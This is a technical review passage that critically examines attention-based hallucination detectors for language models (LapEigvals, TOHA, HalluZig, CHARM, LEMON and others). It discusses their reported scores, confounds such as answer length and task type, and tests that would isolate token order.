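Roughness can never exceed 2, the value when a single token inside the context receives all the attention, so C has to shrink as the context grows, which offsets the factor n in the bound. With two topics and Δ = 1, C can be at most 0.004 for 1,000 pairs and 0.0004 for 10,000. The assumption in step 3 causes this. The combined weights of all adjacent pairs add up to at most 2, so no more than 20 pairs can have a combined weight of 0.1 or more, however long the context is. The theorem is still valid because it fixes the length in advance.

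The most serious problem is that order carries no information in this toy model. Because the tokens are independent, every order of the same weights is equally likely, and the expected roughness works out as

2 × (expected Σ p_j² − 1/N)

for N context tokens. This is a measure of concentration. More topics can raise expected roughness in this model only by making attention more concentrated, and shuffling the weights would make no difference on average. The theorem therefore can't support the claim that roughness reveals something that concentration misses. Qi and colleagues present it only as intuition from a simplified setting and say that real attention is far more complex.

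Cao and colleagues make a more relevant argument about images. They keep the mass and the number of attended patches fixed and show that arrangement alone changes the energy, which grows when the attended area breaks into separate pieces. For example, if a head spreads all its attention evenly over 16 patches, the Laplacian energy is 0.40 when the patches form one square block and 0.61 when they form four separate blocks of four.

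Concentration can still raise the energy more than fragmentation does. If all the attention falls on one block of four patches, the energy is 1.22, so attention concentrated on a small object looks more suspicious than fragmented attention to a large one. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that models are more prone to hallucinate small, inconspicuous objects because such objects are harder to recognise. Energy might therefore partly track object size. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the score they use in practice also includes attention mass, because they don't rescale the weights.

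### Tests that would isolate order

The most direct test is to shuffle each head's context weights before filtering, then retrain the detector. Shuffling leaves mass, entropy and effective support unchanged. If AUROC also stays the same, order contributes nothing. A single random shuffle adds noise that could lower AUROC even if order were useless, so averaging the squared energy over many shuffles or using the formula above would be better.

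*VAttnPO* (2026) uses a control of this kind for a different purpose. It trains vision-language models by giving more credit to response tokens whose attention resembles a reference distribution over image patches. The control permutes the reference distribution across patches, which preserves its entropy and concentration but breaks its correspondence with the image. For a given input, the permutation stays the same across all responses and throughout training.

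Another test is to compare hallucinated and supported tokens on which a head has the same attention mass and the same effective support. Qi and colleagues present two pairs of tokens but don't show that they match on both measures. Comparing average energies across many matched pairs would also show the direction of the effect, which is still unknown.

The tokens should also match on position in the response. *HaloProbe* (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of about 5,000 photographs and found that attention to the image was higher overall for correctly named objects, but higher for hallucinated objects at most individual positions. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because hallucinated objects tend to come later in the response, when attention to the image is lower. In the robustness study of vision-language models, asking for small objects first made position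 a poor predictor of hallucination, and two attention-based detectors that depend on position performed worse.

A matched comparison of energies should try several measures of attention concentration, because differences in where attention falls can depend on the measure used. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) examines how far away tokens attend in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. By normalised entropy, low-entropy tokens attend slightly farther away than high-entropy ones. By raw entropy, which grows with the number of visible tokens, low-entropy tokens attend to closer text than high-entropy ones.

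A third test would train a probe on mass and entropy, then add high-frequency energy. Any improvement would show that energy contains information the other two lack. That information might not be about token order, because energy combines mass and concentration in a way that a linear probe might not reproduce. Including unfiltered energy with mass and entropy from the start would remove most of that doubt. Researchers should compute error bars by resampling whole responses instead of single tokens.

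Nobody seems to have published any of these tests for text, and the conference paper by Qi and colleagues appears to have no public reviews. In October 2026, Volodichev and colleagues reimplemented five published attention detectors, including Lookback Lens and SinkProbe, but not the frequency detector. The closest comparison is by Cao and colleagues, who worked with images and found that choosing layers by energy reduced invented objects more than choosing them by mass or entropy. A filter based on first differences, the closest equivalent of roughness, did slightly worse than the Laplacian but better than entropy. However, Cao and colleagues tested each statistic separately and never shuffled the image patches.

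## Attention as a graph and detectors trained on whole attention maps

High-frequency energy depends on how a head arranges its attention along the context, but it reduces each row to one number. Another group of detectors treats the attention matrix as a graph. Each token is a node, and each attention weight is a link from the attending token to the token it attends to. In the "rainy season" matrix, the strongest link between two different tokens runs from "rain" to "rainy", with a weight of 0.59.

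A graph records which tokens are linked, but not their positions in the text. The causal mask preserves some information about order, since a token can only link to itself and to earlier tokens. But most of these detectors ignore the direction of the links or delete the links among prompt tokens, so they mainly test whether connections matter rather than whether Qi and colleagues are right about order.

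### Eigenvalues that are diagonal entries

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, suspected that hallucination goes with bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. Graph theorists often study bottlenecks through a matrix called the Laplacian. The detector, LapEigvals, defines it for each head as

L = D − A

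where A is the attention matrix and D is a diagonal matrix. The entry d_ii is the average weight that token i receives from itself and all later tokens, which is the same quantity as the sink score in SinkProbe.

The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which L − λI has a determinant of zero. Because L is lower triangular, only its diagonal affects that determinant, as in LLM-Check, and the eigenvalues are simply the diagonal entries:

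λ_i = d_ii − p_ii

This is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself.

| Token | Average received | Weight on itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.36 | 1.00 | −0.64 |
| rainy | 0.47 | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| season | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| expect | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| rain | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

LapEigvals sorts these eigenvalues, which discards their positions, and keeps the largest 5 to 100 per head. It then compresses them to 512 numbers and feeds those to a logistic regression. The word with the evidence, "rainy", comes third here, and the last token of any text has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The first token can attend only to itself, so its eigenvalue is never positive. A strong sink there therefore moves down the ranking, whereas SinkProbe ranks it first.

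The eigenvalues in LapEigvals depend on the links between tokens only through the column averages, whereas the Laplacian eigenvalues of an undirected graph depend on the whole pattern of links. If "rain" moved 0.1 of its attention from "rainy" to "season", and "expect" moved 0.1 from "season" to "rainy", both tokens would distribute their attention differently, but every eigenvalue would stay the same. LapEigvals therefore doesn't preserve token order or which token attends to which.

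LapEigvals outperformed the most similar methods. Across three models and six question-answering datasets, its AUROC averaged 0.815 and was the highest in 14 of the 18 combinations. The eigenvalues of A, which are the sorted self-attention weights, averaged 0.788, and the log-determinant of each head, which sums the logarithms of those weights, averaged 0.781. The gap between LapEigvals and the sorted self-attention weights was widest on CoQA, whose questions come with passages, where they scored 0.821 and 0.759 respectively.

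Extra capacity can't explain why LapEigvals outperforms the self-attention weights, because both sets of features pass through the same compression and classifier. But LapEigvals adds information about incoming attention, which a plain column average would also supply, so the result isn't evidence that graph structure helps. The labels record whether GPT-4o-mini judged an answer correct, not whether a passage supported it.

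### The cost of attaching a response to its prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called TOHA. For each attention head, TOHA gives every link between tokens a length of one minus its attention weight and ignores the link's direction. It sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero, which in effect merges the prompt into a single node. It then finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. The head's score is this total length divided by the number of response tokens. A high score means that the response is only weakly connected to the prompt.

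In the "rainy season" example, the shortest link for "expect" is to "season", with length 0.70, and the shortest for "rain" is to "rainy", with length 0.41. The total length is 1.11, or about 0.56 per response token.

Subtracting each response token's largest weight on an earlier token from one, then adding the results, gives the same total. The two calculations differ only when a later token has two strong links. If "rain" gave 0.59 to "rainy" and 0.35 to "expect", attaching "expect" through "rain" would give a shorter distance (0.65) than attaching it through "season" (0.70). "Expect" would then depend on a token that did not exist when the model processed it. So TOHA discards generation order as well as the order of the context, and its score is close to the average maximum weight, a familiar measure of concentration.

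Attention sinks should distort this score, because the start token belongs to the prompt. A head that gives that token 0.95 of its attention gets a score of 0.05, as if the response were firmly grounded. Bazarova and colleagues found that in the heads TOHA selects, hallucinated responses often attend strongly to the first token, and that many of these heads are among the model's best at copying. Hallucinated responses still score higher, so copying in grounded responses must produce even stronger links to the prompt than the sink does.

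TOHA uses 100 labelled responses to rank the heads by how much their scores differ between hallucinated and supported text, then averages the scores of at most ten heads. The table gives its AUROC.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| XSum | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CoQA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
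| SQuAD | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The last two rows probably overstate how well the method works. On those datasets, Bazarova and colleagues counted an answer as supported only if it matched the reference exactly, and as a hallucination only if it had little overlap with the reference and GPT-4o then confirmed it. They excluded everything in between. Reference answers in SQuAD are usually short phrases, while the prompt asked for a complete sentence, so the two classes may differ in length and form as well as in support. Scores are much lower on RAGTruth, which has human labels on ordinary responses.

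Bazarova and colleagues also tested the full graph, including the links among prompt tokens. On CoQA this lowered AUROC from about 0.90 to 0.60 for one model and 0.75 for the other. On RAGTruth questions it fell from 0.65 to 0.38 for one model and from 0.76 to 0.37 for the other. Scores so far below chance suggest an effect of length. The prompt's links add a large amount that does not depend on the response, and dividing by the number of response tokens shrinks that amount for long responses. If hallucinated responses tend to be longer, they will look safer. The experiment is a good reason to leave out the prompt's links, but it provides little evidence on whether connectivity beats simple statistics.

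In a comparison of trained classifiers on RAGTruth questions, one that used TOHA's statistic from every head scored 0.86 for Mistral-7B and 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, while one that used attention entropy scored 0.75 and 0.38. The score of 0.38 means that the classifier learned a pattern that reversed on the test set, so these tests must be noisy. The comparison also leaves out the average maximum weight, the one simple statistic that TOHA nearly reproduces.

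Capacity and training data are unlikely alternative explanations here, because TOHA has almost nothing to fit. Averaging the four best copying heads, without any labels, still scored 0.66 on RAGTruth questions for Mistral-7B and 0.62 for Llama-2-7B.

### Loops that survive from layer to layer

LapEigvals and TOHA compute their statistics separately for each head. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) instead follows the graph through the layers. It averages the heads in each layer, keeps the strongest tenth of the weights as links and looks for loops, which are closed paths along the links. For example, the tokens "rain", "rainy" and "season" form a loop if each pair is linked.

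To compare two successive layers, HalluZig inserts a third graph between them that contains the links of both. The sequence therefore alternates between adding and removing links, which is why the technique is called zigzag persistence. A loop survives from one layer to the next if all its links are among the strongest in both. If the next layer loses the link between "season" and "rainy", the loop ends there. HalluZig records the layers at which each loop appears and vanishes, and discards loops that last fewer than five layers. It turns the rest into a small heat map, which it feeds to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

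HalluZig keeps the order of the layers, which the other detectors in this group mostly ignore. It does not keep the order of the tokens, the order of generation or the differences between heads. Samaga and colleagues expect supported text to have stable loops and hallucinated text to have many short-lived ones.

The number of loops depends heavily on the length of the text. In a connected graph, the number of independent loops is

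links − tokens + 1

Keeping a tenth of the 4,950 possible links among 100 tokens leaves 495 links and 396 loops. Keeping the same share among 200 tokens leaves 1,990 links and 1,791 loops. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the loops by about 4.5, whether or not the text contains a hallucination, and the random forest can learn from this effect of length. Similarly, the number of loops that persist from one layer to the next depends mostly on how many strong links the two layers share, which can be counted without topology.

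The headline results come from the best of several runs. The table compares them with the five-run average and with Samaga and colleagues' reimplementation of LapEigvals.

| Dataset and model | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, average | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.539 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
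| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.693 |

On average, HalluZig performs better on TruthfulQA and worse on NQ-Open. Binkowski and colleagues reported 0.829 for LapEigvals on TruthfulQA with the larger model in their own paper. Samaga and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to class imbalance, because their labels left only 91 answers in the smaller class.

On RAGTruth summaries, the only one of these tests with a supplied text, HalluZig scored 0.734 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.542 for LLM-Check's attention score. HalluZig used a random forest trained on labelled summaries, while LLM-Check's score needed no training, so labelled data could account for much of the difference. HalluZig's result fell to 0.515 when the loops were reduced to a single number, the entropy of their lifetimes.

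The best evidence for tracking attention across layers is an ablation by Samaga and colleagues, in which analysing each layer separately lowered F1 by about 13 points. They also report that the first 70 percent of the layers give 98 percent of the full F1 on FAVA, a set of encyclopedia-style passages. The 98 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 60 percent of the test passages seem to contain hallucinations. A detector that flagged every passage would therefore already have an F1 of about 0.75, compared with HalluZig's average of about 0.81.

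### Passing messages along attention links

The detectors so far start from a statistic that someone designed. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, train a neural network on the graph itself. In their detector, CHARM, each token starts with a list of its self-attention weights in all heads. The network then updates every token in rounds:

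new h_i = up(h_i, average over j of msg(h_j, p_ij, type_ij))

Here h_i is the current description of token i, and p_ij lists the attention weights from token i to token j in every head. The label type_ij marks whether token j belongs to the prompt or the response. The functions msg and up are small networks that CHARM learns from labelled tokens. In the first round, "expect" receives a message from "season". In the second, "rain" receives a message from "expect" that already reflects the message from "season".

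Unlike detectors that keep one number per head, CHARM can detect whether two heads attend to the same token, because each message contains the attention weights of all heads. It also keeps the direction of links among response tokens, which preserves part of the generation order.

CHARM doesn't keep the order of the context. The version that Frasca and colleagues tested deletes all links among prompt tokens, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Rearranging the prompt tokens together with their weights would therefore leave every prediction unchanged. This means CHARM cannot compute roughness or high-frequency energy, although self-attention weights contain some information about position because early tokens divide their attention among fewer tokens.

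Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM subsumes two earlier attention heuristics. For texts of limited length, some setting of its networks reproduces the lookback ratio to any desired precision. Another setting reproduces the attention score of LLM-Check, provided no self-attention weight is too close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training finds these settings. It also doesn't extend in any obvious way to LapEigvals or SinkProbe, which need the attention a token receives from later tokens, because CHARM passes messages only from earlier tokens to later ones.

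The part of the proof about the lookback ratio assumes that every link is present, so it also doesn't cover the tested version of CHARM, which sets all attention weights of 0.05 or less to zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over an 840-token prompt gives each token about 0.001, so all its links to the prompt are removed.

The comparison with Lookback Lens uses Llama-2-7B-Chat and the questions and news summaries from Chuang and colleagues. Frasca and colleagues kept whole responses together when splitting the data, instead of using the original random split. The table gives token-level AUROC and area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is more sensitive to false alarms when hallucinated tokens are rare.

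| Detector | Questions, AUROC | Questions, AUPR | Summaries, AUROC | Summaries, AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, original penalty | 0.708 | 0.310 | 0.719 | 0.174 |
| Lookback Lens, tuned penalty | 0.719 | 0.343 | 0.744 | 0.197 |
| CHARM | 0.748 | 0.403 | 0.754 | 0.227 |
| CHARM with hidden states added | 0.722 | 0.355 | 0.709 | 0.198 |

CHARM leads the original Lookback Lens by about 4 AUROC points on both tasks. Tuning a single setting of Lookback Lens's logistic regression cuts that lead to 2.9 points on questions and 1.0 on summaries. CHARM's AUPR lead over the tuned version is larger, at 6.0 points on questions and 3.0 on summaries.

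To test whether the graph matters, Frasca and colleagues removed all links and retrained. On summaries, AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708. But removing the links also removes every attention weight between different tokens, leaving only self-attention and, optionally, hidden states. The resulting score is below that of the tuned Lookback Lens, which has no graph but does use attention totals. The ablation therefore shows that attention to other tokens is useful, but not whether the pattern of links adds anything beyond total attention.

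Raising CHARM's attention threshold from 0.001 to 0.5 reduced the average graph for questions from about 198,000 links to 1,100, yet AUPR fell only from 0.401 to 0.384. Most of what CHARM learns from attention therefore comes from a small number of very strong links, not from fine variation among the weak weights.

### A detector for models it has never seen

CHARM learns what particular heads do, so it is tied to one model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed LEMON to avoid this. LEMON's graph stores the attention weights for each pair of tokens as a grid of layers and heads, and its network respects certain symmetries of that grid.

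The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so renumbering them, along with their parameters, leaves the model's output unchanged. LEMON is designed so that renumbering heads doesn't change its score either. If two heads give weights of 0.6 and 0.1 to a token, swapping the heads swaps LEMON's corresponding internal values but leaves the final score the same. LEMON also ignores a shift of all layers, with the last wrapping round to the first, even though changing the order of layers changes the model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe this invariance as a modelling assumption that helps with models of different depths.

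After message passing, LEMON runs a small transformer over the tokens in sequence, with each token attending only to those before it. This keeps token order and generation order, but LEMON discards the identity of the heads. It also uses the probability that the language model assigned to each response token, so it does not rely on attention alone.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth the same way as Lookback Lens, training on five models and testing on the sixth. Qwen2.5-32B labelled the responses of the three models that RAGTruth does not cover. The table gives the average AUROC. The "separate heads" version applies the same function to each head independently, while the "mixed" version also combines information across heads and layers.

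| Version | Separate heads | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Full LEMON | 0.694 | 0.678 |
| Without the transformer that reads tokens in order | 0.689 | 0.680 |
| Without token probabilities | 0.656 | 0.646 |

A baseline that used only token probabilities scored 0.598, and CHARM scored 0.481, which is no better than guessing. A version of LEMON with ordinary networks in place of the symmetric ones scored 0.587. This is strong evidence that LEMON's advantage doesn't come from capacity, since the ordinary networks can treat each head differently but do much worse on a new model.

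A version of LEMON that processed only the token probabilities reached 0.645, so adding attention raises the score by about 5 points.

The result without the transformer is the most relevant to token order. Removing the transformer lowered AUROC by half a point in one version and raised it slightly in the other, so reading the tokens in sequence adds almost nothing to the graph, at least for transfer between models. This doesn't quite test Qi and colleagues' claim, because the transformer reads the tokens' descriptions after message passing, not the raw attention weights along one row. A pattern of order specific to one model's heads also wouldn't transfer to another model.

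LEMON also transferred to ten further models on two sets of questions without supplied passages, averaging 0.677 compared with 0.538 for token probabilities. Results ranged from about 0.55 for Phi-4-mini to 0.80 for SmolLM2-1.7B, with 100 or fewer test items per model. Varied training data helps but isn't essential, since LEMON still beat the baselines when Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on one model and tested it on the other five.

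### Ruling out capacity and tuning

The rival explanations remain open for CHARM. Its search grid had 576 combinations of settings, while the tuned Lookback Lens had 12 values of one penalty. CHARM also lost its lead in one of two transfer tests. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, it scored 0.641 and the tuned Lookback Lens scored 0.686. In the other direction, CHARM led by 0.655 to 0.620. A more flexible classifier that partly fits patterns specific to its training task would produce these results. However, adding hidden states lowered the score, so more inputs and parameters don't guarantee a higher one.

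A fair control would train a network of the same size on each head's attention mass, entropy and maximum weight for every response token, with the same labels and the same amount of tuning. Another would apply the shuffling test for token order to CHARM, using a different order for each head so that two heads that had attended to the same word no longer would. If CHARM scored as well after retraining on the shuffled graphs, its advantage over Lookback Lens could not come from the links between response and context.

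## Performance on new data, comparison with other signals, and cost

Most of the scores so far come from detectors trained and tested on the same dataset. Volodichev and colleagues tested attention detectors across six datasets, measured what attention adds to other signals from the same model, and worked out how much computation the statistics require.

### Transfer across six datasets

The transfer test uses HaluBench, whose sources differ widely. CovidQA and PubMedQA contain medical questions, FinanceBench uses company filings, and many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic. RAGTruth and HaluEval supply more general questions. Qwen3-8B serves as a reader model, processing answers it did not write.

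For each detector, Volodichev and colleagues chose one setting, such as a layer or a small group of heads, using about 150 labelled answers from one source. They then tested the detector on all six sources. RAUQ has no setting to choose. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six fitting sources.

| Detector | Same source | Other five sources | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
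| INTRYGUE | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Sink rate of induction heads | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| LLM-Check | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| TOHA | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Lookback Lens, up to ten heads | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

INTRYGUE chooses only how many induction heads to use, which leaves little room for overfitting. The Lookback Lens variant chooses up to ten of the reader's 1,152 heads, and 150 labels is a small sample for that choice. The variant averages the chosen heads' ratios, whereas the original trains a coefficient for every head, so the result does not show that the original would also fall to chance.

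A small loss also doesn't mean good performance. The best averages are around 0.65, and scores differ greatly between datasets. In the next table, INTRYGUE and Lookback Lens use settings chosen on the five sources other than the one in the row.

| Tested on | RAUQ | INTRYGUE | Lookback Lens, up to ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| CovidQA | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| PubMedQA | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
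| FinanceBench | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| DROP | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| HaluEval | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

On FinanceBench, no method scored above 0.53, whichever source it was fitted on, including FinanceBench itself. On DROP, INTRYGUE scored 0.38 to 0.41, so it tended to give supported answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones. These DROP scores are only just distinguishable from chance, because each test set has 138 to 166 answers and the typical margin of error is about 0.09.

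### How a signal reverses direction

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the statistic carries information, but its relation to hallucination is the reverse of the one assumed. On the same RAGTruth answers, Lookback Lens scored 0.88 when its heads were chosen on RAGTruth and 0.31 when they were chosen on CovidQA. Choosing heads on all six sources together gave 0.36, because a single choice had to serve datasets in which the relation runs in opposite directions.

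Answer length can cause such a reversal even if a head always behaves in the same way. The head in the earlier example gives 0.8 of its attention to a context of 400 tokens, whatever the response. Its lookback ratio is 0.09 after 10 response tokens and 0.50 after 100. If the hallucinated answers in one dataset have 10 tokens and the supported ones have 100, the hallucinated answers end with the lower ratio, which fits the premise of Lookback Lens. If another dataset has long hallucinated answers and short supported ones, the same head reverses the ranking completely. A detector with a fixed direction cannot adjust to this, though a probe trained on the new dataset could do so by changing the sign of its coefficient.

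The reversal on DROP seems to come from output entropy, since the sink rate alone scored about 0.55 and multiplying it by output entropy lowered the score. Copying seems a less likely cause, even though a correct total often doesn't appear in the passage and a wrong answer may repeat a number that does. The highest entropy in a response, which INTRYGUE uses for long responses, tends to rise with the number of tokens. This could explain the reversal if DROP's supported answers are longer, but Volodichev and colleagues do not report answer lengths for DROP separately.

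### Answers that reveal their own label

A detector can also score well without using the context. Volodichev and colleagues trained a classifier on counts of the words and word pairs in each answer, with more weight on rare ones. The classifier had no access to the context or the question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.842 on unfiltered HaluBench.

Most of this comes from HaluEval, whose hallucinated answers are much longer than its supported ones. Word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.970 on HaluEval's 10,000 answers, higher than the 0.941 that Aiersilan reported for first-layer attention entropy on HaluEval questions. Answer length could therefore explain that result, even if attention entropy doesn't reflect evidence in the passage.

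To remove the shortcut, Volodichev and colleagues kept equal numbers of supported and hallucinated HaluEval answers at each length, which left only 1,108 of the 10,000. They used the filtered data for the transfer test above and for the comparisons below. After filtering, length no longer helps detect hallucinations on HaluEval, and the word-counting classifier drops to 0.663 on the whole benchmark.

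Even after filtering by length, HaluEval isn't realistic, because its hallucinations come from a model that was told to produce them. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared such errors with natural ones. A Mistral-7B model fine-tuned as a detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth questions and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, a new benchmark of natural errors. High scores on HaluEval are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch the errors models make without being told to.

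Answer length can also be a shortcut for detecting natural errors. On RAGTruth questions, hallucinated answers tend to be longer, and length alone gives an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.72. *The Illusion of Progress* found a similar problem in questions without a supplied text. EigenScore, a detector that measures how much hidden states vary across several sampled answers, had a correlation with answer length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

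Sometimes length affects the labels. Many studies label an answer as wrong if it shares too few words with a short reference answer. In the same study, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual overlap threshold, whether or not they were correct, so a detector that responds to length would look accurate under these labels.

### Task type as a shortcut

In RAGTruth, the task alone predicts much of the label. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. For Llama-2-7B, this rule reached an AUROC of 0.712, close to the 0.733 and 0.746 of the two versions of ReDeEP.

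The rule works because hallucination rates differ so much between tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues' results imply that 123 of the 150 data-to-text responses in the test set contain a hallucination, but only 52 of the 150 answers and 51 of the 150 summaries. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 hallucinated responses and leaves 197 of 224 supported ones alone. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of these two shares:

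(123/226 + 197/224) / 2 = 0.712

The token version of ReDeEP did much worse within each task, scoring 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text writing. This weakens the earlier evidence for ReDeEP's context and knowledge scores, since a detector could reach the pooled score mainly by responding to structured data in the prompt. Results that treat the tasks separately, such as those of Qi and colleagues, do not have this problem.

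ReDeEP's settings also transferred poorly. On Dolly, another dataset of questions with supplied texts, ReDeEP scored 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Signals other than attention can also transfer poorly. The score of a logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's hidden states fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth, with all tasks pooled, to 0.514 on SQuAD.

Detectors seem to transfer less well to a new dataset than to a new generator. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) trained a detector on features of the text, such as overlap with the source and scores from an entailment model. Its token-level AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.840. Training on five of the six RAGTruth generators and testing on the sixth lowered this only to 0.808 on average. Training on RAGTruth and testing on PsiloQA, a question-answering dataset, gave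 0.634, and the reverse gave 0.744.

### Long documents

In practice, supplied texts are often longer than those in the older benchmarks. Contexts in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000, compared with an average of 1,300 for RAGTruth questions. Chen and colleagues found that six detectors, none based on attention, all did worse when the context exceeded 5,000 characters. The fine-tuned Mistral model's F1 fell from 0.725 on the shortest contexts to 0.504 on the longest, and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, fell from 0.712 to 0.621. F1 depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated, so differences in that share between short and long contexts could account for part of the fall.

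ReDeEP could not process 14 to 22 percent of the responses when Chen and colleagues ran it on Llama 2 models, which have a context window of only 4,096 tokens. They call this a structural limitation of attention-based detection, but a newer model with a longer window would remove at least that obstacle.

Labels also get worse as documents get longer. A language model that labelled TRIVIA+ answers agreed with the human labels only 74.9 percent of the time. Many attention studies rely on such automatic labels, usually after checking them on a small sample of much shorter texts.

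### What attention adds to hidden states

A model that processes an answer also produces hidden states and next-token probabilities at no extra cost, so attention is worth computing only if it adds something to them. Volodichev and colleagues compared four groups of features:

- seven attention statistics from the strongest induction heads, based on maximum weight, entropy, effective support and attention to the first token
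- the largest sink scores of every head, compressed to 64 numbers
- the hidden states of one middle layer, also compressed to 64 numbers
- nine features of the next-token probabilities

They trained a logistic regression on each group and on several combinations, with readers of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC for the largest reader and for two baselines that prompt a language model to judge the answer.

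| Detector | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench, filtered | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of the answer, no context | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Seven attention statistics | 0.856 | 0.660 | 0.645 |
| Sink scores of all heads | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.803 |
| Hidden states | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| Hidden states and sink scores | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.752 |
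| Qwen3.5-9B as a judge | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.786 |

On HaluBench and TRIVIA+, the seven attention statistics detect hallucinations no better than the answer's word count does. The sink scores do far better, and they roughly match the hidden states when both use the same number of inputs.

These results are more favourable to attention signals than Aiersilan's, where linear probes on hidden states scored 0.904 to 1.000, far above attention entropy on every dataset except HaluEval. But Aiersilan compared a trained probe with a single average of attention entropy over heads.

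Adding attention significantly improved F1 in 6 of the 12 combinations of dataset and reader, and never significantly lowered it. In two of the six, the improvement was significant only over next-token probabilities, the weakest alternative. In the other four, attention significantly improved on hidden states, twice on RAGTruth with the seven statistics and twice on HaluBench with the sink scores. No gain on TRIVIA+ was significant. When a detector had both hidden states and next-token probabilities, adding the seven statistics gave no significant improvement on any dataset.

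The gains on HaluBench are more convincing than those on RAGTruth. Sink scores raised AUROC on HaluBench by about 0.03 for the two largest readers. On RAGTruth, the seven statistics raised the smallest reader's F1 from 0.557 to 0.637 but its AUROC only from 0.864 to 0.871, so most of the F1 gain probably comes from where the threshold fell. Even on HaluBench, the advantage may not be specific to attention, because the sink scores cover every layer and the hidden states come from only one. Adding hidden states from more layers would control for this.

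Attention also complements text features. Itkin had Qwen3-14B read RAGTruth responses from open models and compared its lookback ratios with text features, using the same small recurrent network for both. The token-level AUROC was 0.838 with lookback ratios, 0.819 with text features and 0.866 with both.

The recurrent network itself made a large difference. The lookback ratios scored only 0.73 with the usual logistic regression. Hallucinated tokens come in runs. In RAGTruth, 90.2 percent of tokens that follow a hallucinated token are also hallucinated, compared with 0.6 percent of those that follow a supported token. A network that reads the whole response can use clear cases to classify their neighbours.

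To test whether order matters, Itkin shuffled the response tokens before training on the text features, which lowered AUROC from 0.840 to 0.791. This suggests that the order of the response matters, and it is better evidence than the unsuccessful LSTM experiments of Matys and colleagues, which suggested the opposite. The test did not address the order of the context tokens, because the lookback ratio discards that order before the input reaches the network.

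### Reader models and prompted judges

Reader models make it possible to check closed systems, since they need only the context and the finished text.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, trained an ensemble of classifiers on 72,135 samples from five datasets, using eighteen features that include each head's attention to the source document. They tried seven reader models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. According to Itkin, the best reached an AUROC of 0.836 on RAGTruth, and all seven were within 2.3 points of each other despite the eighteen-fold difference in size.

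A reader can also process the same answer twice. In Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, an open model reads the answer once with the retrieved documents and once without them. For each answer token i, the detector takes the difference Δh_i between the two hidden states. A small difference suggests that the documents did not influence the token. However, a token may rest on a fact that the answer has already taken from the documents. CORTEX therefore uses attention to compute how much of the change came through earlier answer tokens:

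c_i = Δh_i − Σ α_ij Δh_j, summed over earlier answer tokens j

Here α_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j when the documents are present. A classifier receives both Δh_i and c_i. CORTEX uses attention to trace influence within the answer, and its main evidence comes from removing the documents. It scored higher than five other detectors, including LLM-Check, on RAGTruth questions and HalluRAG with all three readers. The comparison did not include Lookback Lens.

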